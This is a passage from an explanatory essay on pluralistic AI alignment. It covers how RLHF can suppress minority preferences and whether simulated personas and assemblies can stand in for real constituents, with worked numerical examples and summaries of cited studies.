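How often raters choose A depends only on the gap between the scores. They choose it half the time when the gap is 0 and 73 per cent of the time when the gap is 1.

The developer looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Suppose 70 per cent of raters always prefer A and 30 per cent always prefer B. If p is the probability the formula gives to A, the average log-probability of the choices is 0.7 ln p + 0.3 ln(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.7. The fitted gap between the two scores is therefore ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

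The gap would also be 0.85 if every rater preferred A but chose B by mistake 30 per cent of the time. As with the divided town and the coin-tossing town, we can't tell these populations apart from one observation per person. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call the fitted scores the preferences of a "mythical user". In this example the mythical user mildly prefers A and sometimes wavers, which isn't true of any real rater.

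### Which step loses the minority?

Fitting the reward model discards who disagreed but preserves how many did, since a reward gap of 0.85 converts back to 70 and 30 per cent. The minority's share can disappear in the next step, when the developer trains the language model to score well. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, this training multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(0.85/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If the starting odds are equal and β is 1, the trained model gives A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent. If β is 0.1, the odds become (7/3)¹⁰, or nearly 4,800 to 1, and the model gives A 99.98 per cent of the time.

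Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that, with no penalty, the trained model always gives the majority's answer, even if the majority is only 51 per cent. They also show that setting β to 1 preserves the raters' proportions only if the starting model gives both answers equally often. If 70 per cent of raters prefer answer A, a model that starts by giving A 90 per cent of the time gives it 95 per cent of the time after training, while one that starts at 10 per cent reaches only 21 per cent. Training cannot introduce an answer that the starting model never gives, whatever its reward. Xiao and colleagues call this extreme case "preference collapse". It can happen even with a perfect reward model, so collecting better ratings would not prevent it.

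To see whether real models start with such lopsided odds, Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of answers from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The starting model very often gave one answer in a pair nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. Xiao and colleagues suspect that length is partly responsible, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer texts are usually far less likely. If so, the lopsided odds are weaker evidence about opinions, because a model could produce two opinions equally often, in thousands of different wordings, and still assign one particular short text a far higher probability than one particular long one.

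Their remedy replaces the penalty with a bonus for variety, −log π(y), where π(y) is the model's probability of giving answer y. The best solution is then proportional to exp(r(y)), which gives 70/30 from any starting model. Applying the bonus to every possible string of tokens made OPT-1.3B's text extremely unpredictable, because most strings are meaningless and the reward model still gives them some weight. Limiting the bonus to answers that were fairly likely under the starting model reduced the mismatch with the reward model by 29 per cent for Llama and 41 per cent for OPT, compared with standard RLHF.

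### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study "hidden context", which is anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. This helps the majority slightly but drastically harms the students who need the grant.

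Suppose that mentioning the grant lowers satisfaction by 1 point for 80 per cent of students and raises it by 10 points for the other 20 per cent. Average satisfaction rises by 1.2 points, but the fitted reward is higher for leaving the grant out, by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. The comparisons don't record that one group cares ten times as much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method given only anonymous comparisons can always rank answers by average satisfaction, even with unlimited data.

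They also prove that, if raters compare every pair equally often, the fitted reward ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons an answer wins against the others. This ranking can differ from majority rule. Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
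|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest reward, although most raters prefer A to it. Pooling helps the minority here, because B is its favourite and the majority's second choice. If the developer had never included C, A would have won. A would also win if all members of the majority falsely claimed to prefer C to B, which would lower B's average to 40 per cent. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences.

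Hidden context can also come from the instructions given to raters. In one dataset, raters chose the more helpful answer in half the pairs and the less harmful answer in the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model fitted only to the harmlessness ratings preferred the harmful answer 3.7 per cent of the time, compared with 25.1 per cent for one fitted to both halves.

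They then fitted a range of possible scores to each answer, with a wide range indicating disagreement. Ranking answers by the bottom of the range cut the failure rate to 13.4 per cent in the better of two versions and made judgements of helpfulness only slightly less accurate. This pessimistic rule works well against jailbreaks, but it would also penalise any answer that a minority strongly dislikes, including one that mentions the Pell Grant if some users hated that.

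### How far below the best average?

Pooling might be defensible if it made people as satisfied as possible on average. Gölz and colleagues measure how far it can fall short with a ratio called distortion: the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the trained model, in the worst case. Each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person chooses x over y with probability

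1 / (1 + exp(−s(u(x) − u(y))))

where a larger s means that people choose their preferred answer more consistently.

Suppose s is 5 and about 20 per cent of people value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0. The rest value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. When A is compared with another answer, the minority chooses A 99 per cent of the time and the majority chooses it 38 per cent of the time, so A wins about half of its comparisons. All the answers appear to be tied, but A's average utility is 0.20 and that of each other answer is 0.08. The comparisons understate the minority's strong preference because nobody can choose A more than 100 per cent of the time. If there are many answers, a method that relies only on these comparisons will probably pick one other than A, which reduces average utility by a factor of about 2.5.

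Gölz and colleagues prove that every method has a worst case at least this bad if each person makes only one comparison. The exact bound is

(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

which is 2.53 when s is 5. For large s, the worst case for standard RLHF is at least about twice the bound, and it can be far worse when the penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. The next example, adapted from their proof, again uses s = 5.

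| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 97% of people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility for 3% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Share of comparisons won against C | 3.2% | 3.6% | – |
| Average utility | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

If nearly all comparisons involve C, B gets a slightly higher reward than A. If the starting model also almost never gives C, the penalty keeps C rare, and training can push the model from A towards B. This gives a group of 3 per cent its favourite answer and leaves everyone else worse off, so pooling doesn't always favour the majority.

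These are worst cases, not measurements of real chatbots. The last one requires raters to compare answers that the starting model rarely gives, but Xiao and colleagues say that both answers usually come from that model. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when they do.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee about average utility. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture beats more than half the time. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) presents it as an alternative to the Bradley–Terry formula, which cannot represent circular preferences. In the earlier puzzle about the bus, the roads and the library, Nash learning without a penalty would choose each project a third of the time. But in the 70/30 example it would always give A, because B loses more comparisons than it wins. A good guarantee about average utility therefore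 does not protect a minority whose preferences are as strong as everyone else's.

### Training for the worst-off group

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove that the gap between a pooled reward and a group's own reward has a minimum size, which grows as the group becomes smaller or its preferences more distinctive. They also measure the effect by using GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters who want different kinds of answers. The table shows how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices.

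| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so a two-to-one split was already enough to make the reward model useless for the minority.

Their method first sorts the raters into groups, much as k-means does, but assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices. It then trains the language model, at each step, for the group whose reward is lowest. In a small test with GPT-2, 80 per cent of raters wanted positive film reviews and 20 per cent wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced long, positive reviews, while the new method produced short, positive ones.

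In a larger test, Chakraborty and colleagues compared the trained models' answers with the original model's. GPT-4 judged the new method's answers better 57.5 per cent of the time by one group's standards and 60 per cent by the other's. With a single reward model fitted to evenly mixed raters, the figures were 56 and 52 per cent. The test used only 50 prompts, so these differences could easily be chance. The method also sorted raters from an even mixture, so the test doesn't show whether it would find a group that made up only one in eleven raters.

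Deciding which group is worst off is also difficult because Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero. Adding 5 to all of one group's scores makes the group appear better off but leaves its predicted choices unchanged. Comparing satisfaction between groups therefore requires an additional assumption.

Reviews can be both positive and short, but in the 70/30 example one group's gain is the other's loss. Suppose a person's satisfaction is the share of the time that the model gives the answer that person prefers. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, discuss a family of welfare measures with a setting α that controls how much weight the less satisfied get. At α = 0 the measure is average satisfaction, and as α grows it approaches the satisfaction of the worst-off person. If q is the share of the time that the model gives A, then for any α above 0 the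 best q satisfies

q / (1 − q) = (0.7/0.3)^(1/α)

This is exactly what RLHF produces from equal starting odds, with β in place of α.

| α, or β from equal starting odds | Gives A | Gives B | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 0.02% | 70% |
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 58% |
| 2 | 60% | 40% | 54% |
| Very large | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The match holds only when there are two answers with equal starting odds. In that case, a developer who sets β to 0.1 for purely technical reasons can make the same trade-off as someone who has decided to give almost no extra weight to less satisfied people. The worst-off rule in the last row has a drawback too, because it would still give B half the time if only 1 per cent of people wanted B.

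### Three ways to represent disagreement

Sorensen and colleagues set out three goals for pluralistic alignment, which means making AI systems reflect or serve people whose values differ. The first is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas the public considers acceptable.

| Goal | What the model should do | Output in the 70/30 example |
|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Present every reasonable answer | One reply that explains both A and B |
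| Steerable pluralism | Faithfully reflect a view that someone specifies | A when asked for the first group's view, B when asked for the second's |
| Distributional pluralism | Give each answer as often as the population does | A in 70% of replies and B in 30% |

An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant numbers of people agree with it. A model trained with β = 1 from equal odds meets the distributional goal in this example, but a user who asks once will see only A or only B and may never learn that people disagree. An Overton reply avoids this but can make a 70/30 split look even, so Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has. Steering lets each user get the view they prefer, although asking for a broad group's view can bring back the stereotypes found in simulated surveys.

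Sorensen and colleagues also found that ordinary alignment training usually moved models away from the distributional goal. On questions from international surveys, the distance between Llama 2 13B's answers and Americans' answers rose from 0.37 before this training to 0.53 after it, where 0 is a perfect match. These models are old, and the comparison covers several kinds of training at once. Since much of the variety in Olmo 3 disappeared before any preference training, pooled preferences may explain only part of the change.

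*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) reviewed 70 works as of October 2026 and found 29 that specified both a goal and a real population to measure it against. Counting a work once for each combination of goal and population type it covered gives 4 entries for Overton pluralism, 16 for steerable pluralism and 18 for distributional pluralism. None of the Overton work examined which views the members of a particular country or subgroup consider reasonable. Wu and Bodhwani caution that these counts reflect which works they selected, not how mature each approach is.

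*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) trains a single small model to present several views. An earlier system needed separate models for different communities and another model to merge their answers.

Recent attempts to steer models towards a group's views have had encouraging but uneven results. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B examples of a group's opinions before asking for the group's view on a new question. Examples that a model inferred without human help worked about as well as real survey answers, with 82 and 81 per cent accuracy respectively for American political groups. The inferred examples significantly improved accuracy for Democrats and Republicans, but not for independents, or for Nigeria or Russia in a test on countries.

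Mahbub and colleagues counted a survey answer as correct if it matched the group's most common one, so a perfect score was possible even if all disagreement within the group had been lost.

Distributional scores can hide a similar loss. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a group whose answers split 70, 20 and 10 per cent, and a model that predicts 70, 30 and 0. The model misplaces only a tenth of the probability, but it never gives the answer that one person in ten chose.

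### The case for pooling

Some disagreement is error. If every rater really prefers A but picks B by mistake 30 per cent of the time, a model that matches the 70/30 split gives everyone the wrong answer in 30 per cent of replies. Training with β = 0.1 nearly eliminates these wrong answers. The same data therefore support opposite choices of β, depending on why the raters disagreed. Asking each rater twice would help tell error from real preference. If 30 per cent always prefer B, 30 per cent will choose it both times, but if the choices are independent mistakes, only 9 per cent will. Xiao and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 23 and 37 per cent in two well-known RLHF projects, but a single rate doesn't show how much of the disagreement would remain if raters were asked again.

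Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooling ranks answers correctly by average utility when individual departures from the average behave like random noise of the same kind for every answer. This assumption may be reasonable for small differences in wording, but it fails for information about the Pell Grant because some students care about it far more than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, so it is sometimes a safeguard that comparisons tend to understate strong feelings.

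A population's views can also be false or harmful. If 5 per cent of people believed that antibiotics cure colds, a chatbot that matched the population would tell one user in twenty the same. Sorensen and colleagues suggest removing unreasonable answers before matching the rest. Somebody has to decide what is reasonable, and a rule based on popular support could exclude a small minority before training.

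Finally, some systems have to settle on one behavior. Sorensen and colleagues note that random variation may be undesirable in customer support, and Wu and Bodhwani accept that combining preferences is useful when a system must choose an action. Steering works when users can have different things, such as short replies for some and long ones for others. It can't help when an AI system has to recommend one bus fare for a whole town. Some residents will get a fare they don't want, and which residents those are depends partly on whether the system chooses the fare by average satisfaction, the Borda count or the satisfaction of the worst-off group.

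## Can simulated constituents speak for real ones?

A council setting one bus fare for a whole town needs to know what its residents want. Asking them is slow and expensive, and some never reply. Several research groups have therefore tried asking simulated constituents, simulated people whose stated preferences count towards a decision about a policy or how an AI system should behave.

### How 390 people disappear from a vote

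Suppose a town of 1,000 adults is considering a rule that would close the high street to cars. A minority group makes up 20 per cent of the town, and 65 per cent of its members support the rule, compared with 40 per cent of everyone else. The council asks a language model to answer for each resident, and the model always gives the most common answer in that resident's group. This is an extreme case of over-determination, because the group label perfectly predicts every simulated answer.

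| | Real supporters | Real opponents | Simulated supporters | Simulated opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority (200 people) | 130 | 70 | 200 | 0 |
| Everybody else (800 people) | 320 | 480 | 0 | 800 |
| Whole town | 450 | 550 | 200 | 800 |

Support falls from 45 per cent to 20 per cent, a net loss of 250 supporters. The simulation gets more people's views wrong than that, 390 in all, because it counts 320 supporters in the larger group as opponents and 70 opponents in the minority as supporters.

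The simulation also misrepresents who wants the rule. In reality, 71 per cent of supporters belong to the larger group, but all the simulated supporters belong to the minority. The rule therefore looks like a minority demand that everyone else rejects, when both groups are in fact divided over it. It would fail a majority vote either way, but its real supporters need to persuade only 51 more people, compared with 301 in the simulation.

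The council could correct the total by giving the 200 simulated supporters 45 per cent of the weight and the 800 opponents 55 per cent. The simulation would still assign the wrong views to the same 390 people, and checking the total would no longer reveal a problem.

### Preferences for people from the census

In *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) built 1,586 simulated Americans so that developers could test whether an AI system serves people with different values. They started with individual records from a US Census Bureau survey, which preserve real combinations of attributes. They then used published probabilities to add personality traits, and a hand-picked list to add values and quirks. GPT-4 rejected about 8.5 per cent of the profiles as inconsistent and filled in details such as lifestyle.

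To give the simulated people preferences, Castricato and colleagues took 3,868 questions likely to divide opinion from PRISM, a collection of conversations between language models and people in many countries. GPT-4 answered each question without seeing a profile, then rewrote the answer to suit a particular simulated person. The researchers assumed that this person would prefer the rewritten answer. Although GPT-4 had written both answers, they also had it play the person and choose between them, and it picked the rewritten one 96 per cent of the time.

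The check against real people involved 80 participants. Each read one of 20 profiles, imitated that person, and chose between answers to 10 questions. Castricato and colleagues measured agreement between people and models with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For GPT-4, the kappa values were mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. If two raters would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.7 means they agree 85 per cent of the time.

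This result suggests that GPT-4 and the participants had similar ideas about what such a person would like. Both could be wrong in the same way, and a shared stereotype would raise the score. The comparison also used the majority answer of three participants for each profile, which removed any disagreement among them.

There is no direct evidence about minorities, because no participant answered as themselves. Castricato and colleagues warn that role-playing may work less well for marginalised groups. Their dataset is still useful for comparing training methods under identical conditions, but a good score on it doesn't show that any real group is well served. *Whose Personae?* (2025) reviewed 63 similar persona studies and found that 43 per cent targeted an undifferentiated "general population" and only 35 per cent explicitly discussed representativeness.

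### A small cast that matches a survey

Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025), in *Prompts to Proxies*, generate up to 300 varied personas, then choose a smaller, weighted set whose combined answers match a real survey. They don't try to make each persona resemble a real person.

A language model writes the personas from a list of attributes such as political ideology and cognitive biases. To see how much the personas disagree on a question, Wang and colleagues calculate

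H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ / log K

where K is the number of possible answers and pₖ is the share of personas choosing answer k. H is 0 if all the personas agree and 1 if they divide evenly among the answers. The program then generates more personas of the kinds that add the most disagreement, and looks for new attributes that might divide opinion on the questions where H is lowest.

Next, a regression finds the weights that bring the personas' combined answers closest to the real ones. A penalty on large weights pushes many of them to zero, which keeps the set of personas small. Wang and colleagues used 85 per cent of each survey's questions to choose the weights and the rest to test them.

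Across 14 surveys of Americans, the mean squared error on the test questions was 0.014. It was 0.025 for personas generated by simply asking for diverse profiles and 0.029 for personas from PERSONA, even after the same weighting. These figures correspond to typical errors of about 12, 16 and 17 percentage points in the share choosing an answer. On one survey, giving every persona equal weight nearly quadrupled the mean squared error, so much of the accuracy comes from the weights, which are based on real people's answers to the other questions.

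However, these tests compared totals, which can be right for the wrong reasons, as in the reweighted town. Wang and colleagues note that more than one set of personas can produce the same totals. A persona with 10 per cent of the weight need not resemble 10 per cent of the population, or anyone at all. They reweighted personas written for the United States to match answers from Hong Kong, and these personas predicted other Hong Kong answers better on average than personas written for Hong Kong did. The Hong Kong personas did better more often on questions where opinion in the two places differed most. A method chosen for its average accuracy could therefore be worse at predicting a minority's most distinctive views.

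In tests on populations of simulated people, the method recovered minority profiles with small weights, provided there were enough questions. But every persona in those populations was available for selection, which nobody can guarantee for a real public.

Wang and colleagues suggest using the method as a benchmark that any simulation with more personal information should beat. They also suggest using it to estimate how people would have answered questions that an earlier survey left out. In a test of the second use, its mean squared error was 12 per cent lower than the error from assuming opinion had not changed between surveys.

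### A representative for one person

A third approach bases the simulated person on something a real individual has written. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) used records of British groups of three to five people discussing political questions. Each participant wrote an opinion, and a language model acting as mediator drafted a statement the group might accept. The participants then criticised the draft and the mediator revised it.

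Jarrett and colleagues trained models to act as simulated representatives, using the criticisms of 1,828 participants, and tested them on 462 others. The simulated representative replaced only the participant's criticism of a draft. It received the question, the participant's real opinion and the draft, and wrote the criticism that participant might make.

They argue that a representative doesn't have to use the same words as the person, as long as the procedure leads to an outcome the person values equally. By this standard, the trained models did well. When their criticisms replaced one or all of a group's, predicted agreement with the final statement fell little or not at all, whereas it fell significantly with untrained models. But another language model predicted the agreement, and the participants never saw the new statements.

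The result for people with unusual views is more worrying. Jarrett and colleagues noticed that the mediator tended to disregard outlying criticisms, so replacing one participant made little difference even when the representative was poor. If a procedure gives no weight to someone's views, a representative who says nothing will produce the same outcome as that person would have.

One example from Jarrett and colleagues is a participant who accepted a wealth tax but warned that a severe one would drive wealthy people away. The smaller trained model agreed with the draft and praised its grasp of the issue but left out the warning, while the larger one kept it. The researchers intend their representatives for simulation, not as substitutes for human accountability, and say that any procedure improved through simulation still needs testing with real people.

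### Simulated assemblies

A citizens' assembly brings together members of the public to study an issue, discuss it and make a recommendation. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tried to simulate a real one, the deliberative poll South Korea held in 2017 on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. They built 498 simulated participants from the records of people in the poll's first survey, chosen so that the mix of opinion, age and sex matched the real panel's. Each persona gave the person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. Six recent models played the participants, who read summaries of both sides' arguments and then held three rounds of discussion in groups of six.

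The table shows support for resuming construction among those who chose a side.

| Stage | Real panel | Lowest of six models | Highest of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before information | 57.0% | 28.7% | 89.0% |
| After information | 59.3% | 34.0% | 63.3% |
| After discussion | 59.2% | 30.6% | 49.1% |

The real panel recommended resuming construction, but all six simulations ended with a majority for halting it, even though the models gave the real outcome correctly when asked directly. Hiding the plant's name did not bring the results much closer to the panel's. The simulated discussion was much more limited than the real one, which lasted three days and included experts and moderators, but this difference can't explain the first row because those answers came before any discussion.

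When two groups differed by more than 5 points in the real survey, the models usually identified which was more supportive. But their estimates of a group's support were off by an average of 10 to 32 points, depending on the model. In a separate test on eight other policy questions, personas played by GPT-6-sol did no better than chance even at identifying the more supportive group. They picked the right group in 49 of 110 comparisons and the wrong one in 51. Personas within a group also disagreed less than real people do. Two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of options nearly half the time, compared with 4 to 8 per cent for two real people.

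The debates on the policy questions looked convincing because the simulated participants replied to one another, gave reasons for both sides and often changed their minds. To find out why they changed their minds, Jang and colleagues ran the debates again without letting participants see what the others wrote. For five of the six models, the average split of opinion at the end was nearly the same as before. A one-line reminder of their starting position made participants change sides far less often. Most of the apparent persuasion therefore did not depend on hearing anyone else.

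*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) compared groups of five simulated participants with twelve real citizens' assemblies. Before discussion, the average distance between two participants' survey answers was 18.8 for people and about 6.5 for the models. Discussion brought people closer together but moved the models slightly further apart. The models unsurprisingly started close together, since most groups were five copies of one model with identical instructions and a temperature of zero. Mixing models from different companies raised the starting distance only to about 9.5.

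Flechtner also measured whether a group's reasons fit its conclusions. For each pair of participants, one correlation, ρ_C, shows how similarly they rate the arguments, and another, ρ_P, shows how similarly they rank the policies. The group's score is

1 − 2 × average |ρ_C − ρ_P|

Two people who disagree about both arguments and policies can score as high as two who agree about both. The score rose by 0.099 on average in the real assemblies, but by only about 0.029 in the simulated ones, even when the instructions explained how to deliberate well.

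Flechtner then ran a small trial to try to restore the missing variety, using k-means to sort real participants into five types by their views. A language model wrote a profile of each type, and each type got one seat. The average distance between simulated participants rose to 27.7, well above the human level, but the score did not improve. Agreement grew more on policies than on arguments in the real assemblies, but only on arguments in the simulated ones.

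The way Flechtner chose and described the types probably explains some of the excess variety. On one topic, the five types covered 14, 10, 2, 2 and 1 of the 29 real participants, so one person's views had as many seats as those of 14. Each profile also described only the five considerations on which the type differed most from the average. This design keeps rare views from disappearing, but it gives them far more influence than their numbers justify and makes every simulated participant more distinctive than the people behind the type.

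### Starting with real people's statements

Other methods use language models to process what people say instead of inventing it. In Constitutional AI, developers train a model to follow a written list of principles, called a constitution. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked members of the public what those principles should be. The collective version gathers suggested guidelines from the public and selects among them by vote, as *C3AI* (2025) explains. The researchers then group and rewrite the selected guidelines into principles, and train a model on them.

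*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that the resulting model performed at least as well as one trained on the developer's own constitution. It also points out that the process is a kind of majority rule, since the principles most participants choose govern the model for everyone. Under a simple majority vote, the high-street rule would still fail with 45 per cent support, but the council would know that 450 people wanted it and that most of them belonged to the larger group. Researchers can also lose some detail when they combine and rewrite people's suggestions. *C3AI* notes that nobody had yet tested how closely such models follow each individual principle.

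*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for turning many people's written opinions into a short list of statements that guarantees smaller groups a place. Each statement represents an equal share of the participants. A language model writes possible statements and predicts how each participant would rate them. With 100 participants and five statements, the method looks for the statement that 20 people would all rate as highly as possible, assigns it to them, sets them aside and repeats this with the rest.

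With n participants and k statements, the guarantee covers any group of at least n/k people. If all members of such a group would give the same statement a certain rating or higher, at least one of them must rate their own assigned statement at that level or higher. The proof assumes that the language model writes the best possible statements and predicts ratings perfectly.

In the town, a group needs 200 people to be guaranteed one of the five statements. The minority's 130 supporters are too few by themselves, but the guarantee depends on shared opinions, not group labels, so they can join the 320 supporters in the larger group. If everyone on each side would be happy with the same statement, the 450 supporters would get at least two statements, because one would cover 200 of them and leave 250, enough for a second. By the same reasoning, the opponents would also get at least two. A list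 based on the simulated constituents would instead contain one statement in favour and four against.

Fish and colleagues tried the method on abortion policy with 100 Americans, then asked 100 different people to rate the five statements. They assigned each statement to 20 of the new participants, choosing the assignment that gave the highest average rating. Of the 100, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and one rated it below "well". When GPT-4o wrote all five statements at once from the same opinions, the corresponding figures were 78 and three. Because participants were matched to statements they rated highly, these ratings measure how well the five statements could cover the public's views, not how well the model had predicted any individual's.

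The largest group of dissatisfied people that Fish and colleagues found had five members, who preferred a statement calling for abortion to be a crime in all cases. The group was well short of the 20 people needed for the guarantee to apply. But unlike a minority that a simulation has removed, they appeared in the results, and a longer list might have included their view.

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) extended the method to work with imperfect predictions in a follow-up also titled *Generative Social Choice*. The guarantee weakens gradually as the errors grow, so a group may need more members, or a much better alternative statement, before the guarantee protects it. A minority that only just qualifies would lose protection first. They also limit the total length of the list and divide it in proportion to support. If nine people in ten hold one view, that view gets nine-tenths of the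 words, so the list doesn't make the two sides look equally popular.

Flechtner doubts that language models can predict preferences well enough for this method, especially on contested questions. That doubt is reasonable when a model has only a persona, but Fish and colleagues gave their model each participant's own written opinions. Their pilot was about abortion, a highly contested question, and real people rated the final statements. The pilot is therefore better evidence about this method than the simulated assemblies are, although it covers only one topic.

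### Would a perfect prediction be enough?

The strongest practical argument for simulation is that the alternative is often no consultation at all. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, note that most users have little influence over the design of language models. A model can also affect people who never use it, such as patients whose doctors use one to write clinical notes. Ziems and colleagues recommend involving these people throughout the design process, but a developer might find it easier to simulate them, which costs about 80 cents per survey with Wang and colleagues' method.

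Simulation can also expose flaws in a procedure before anyone depends on it. Jarrett and colleagues discovered that their mediator disregarded outlying criticism without needing a perfect copy of any participant. A council could also test a voting procedure by giving simulated residents many different combinations of views and checking whether some minorities always lose. The simulated residents don't have to match the town's population, because the council is testing the procedure rather than deciding what residents want.

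The case is weaker when simulation is meant to include people nobody has consulted. Without a record of a group's views, researchers can't check whether its simulated members are accurate, and getting that record means consulting at least some of the real members. A simulated member could still suggest a concern that the council had overlooked, which the council could then raise with real people. Jang and colleagues think simulation is more promising for bringing out arguments in this way than for predicting public opinion, but they had no data on real people's arguments to test this.

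Better accuracy would answer several objections. It would restore the 390 missing views in the town, correct the average group errors of 10 to 32 points in the reactor poll, and reduce the influence of whoever chooses the model. That influence is now considerable, since initial support for the reactors ranged from 29 to 89 per cent depending on the model. A model could also learn to change its answers in response to the arguments that persuade real people.

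Keeping the predictions accurate would require asking people again, because their values change. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, imagine a personal AI assistant that gradually updates its model of what its user values:

M(t + 1) = (1 − λ)M(t) + λV(t)

In Tomašev and colleagues' model, an assistant estimates a user's position and closes a fixed share, λ, of the gap between its estimate and the user's actual position at each step. If the user's position moves steadily by v at each step, the estimate ends up v/λ behind. For example, if support for the high-street rule rises by 2 points a year and a simulation closes a tenth of the gap each year, its estimate will eventually be 20 points too low. The assistant in the model also pulls its user towards its outdated estimate, which can lock old values in. These results come from a mathematical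 model, not measurements of real users, but the lag would affect any simulated constituent built from old answers.

Even a perfect, constantly updated prediction would not provide consent. If a council knows for certain that a resident would sign a petition, the petition still doesn't have her signature. A resident might also refuse to sign for a reason unrelated to the policy, such as distrust of the council. A good enough model might predict that refusal too, but the prediction would bind the council only if the council chose to be bound by it. But a real resident can complain, go to court or vote against the councillors.

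Simulating a change of mind raises a similar problem. Suppose a simulation correctly predicts that a week of discussion would persuade 60 residents to support the high-street rule. If the council adopts the rule on that basis, those 60 people still oppose it, because the discussion never took place. They have not heard the arguments and can't explain them to their neighbours. A more accurate simulation would not help, because simulating a discussion doesn't change the residents' minds.

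Defenders of simulation can reply that consulting a sample doesn't obtain everyone's consent either. The 100 people who gave Fish and colleagues their opinions on abortion had no authority to agree to anything for other Americans. This is a good reply to anyone who claims that a small survey establishes public consent. But the people in a sample can refuse to take part, and can object when a summary misses their point. Fish and colleagues propose adding a formal chance to object when a decision is important. Participants would vote on one another's statements and on the final list, and the organisers would adopt the list only if the votes showed that every group large enough to deserve a statement had one.

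## Can the lost variety be put back?

A researcher can easily get more varied answers by raising the model's sampling temperature until simulated people disagree as much as real ones do. But if each simulated person answers differently next week, there are no lasting differences between them, as in the coin-tossing town. A remedy should add differences that persist and, ideally, assign them to the right people.

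### Adding noise

In *Beyond the Hivemind*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tried an extreme version of the first approach. At each step, their method discards the unlikely tokens and samples from the rest at a temperature of at least 4, which makes their probabilities much more even. It also tells the model to invent a persona and answer as that person. Across five small open models, the average similarity between answers to the same request fell from about 0.85 to 0.65. At a temperature of 4, the text stayed fairly coherent, and a language model acting as judge gave it an average score above 7.5 out of 10.

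That could help someone who wants many different story ideas. It is less useful for simulating a population, because the model invents the personas and nothing ties their answers to what any real group thinks.

Test-retest reliability helps separate lasting differences from noise. It is the correlation between people's answers to a question and their answers when asked again. It is 1 if everyone repeats their first answer, and close to 0 if the first answers don't help predict the second. For simulated people, it equals the between-person share of variance, which was 1 in the divided town and 0 in the coin-tossing town.

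Bang and colleagues used this measure to test several common remedies, including raising the temperature, adding backstories, and telling the model that real people often hold mixed views. They compared the results with those of a group of Americans who answered 14 political questions twice, ten days apart. The remedies generally reduced the excess correlation between opinions on unrelated issues. But with the open model Qwen3.8-27B, the simulated people's reliability was only 33 to 59 per cent of the human level. They switched sides on a question in 15 to 18 per cent of cases, compared with 8.1 per cent for real people, so a researcher using the simulated people to track opinion would see about twice as much change as there really was.

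Noise lowers correlations by a simple rule. If ρ is the correlation between people's stable opinions on two issues, and R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two questions, then

observed correlation = ρ × √(R₁R₂)

Suppose the correlation between answers to two questions is 0.2 among real people and 0.6 in a simulation where everyone gives the same answers each time they are asked. Adding enough noise to cut the reliability of both answers to one-third lowers the simulated correlation to 0.2, but the simulated people's underlying opinions are as closely linked as before.

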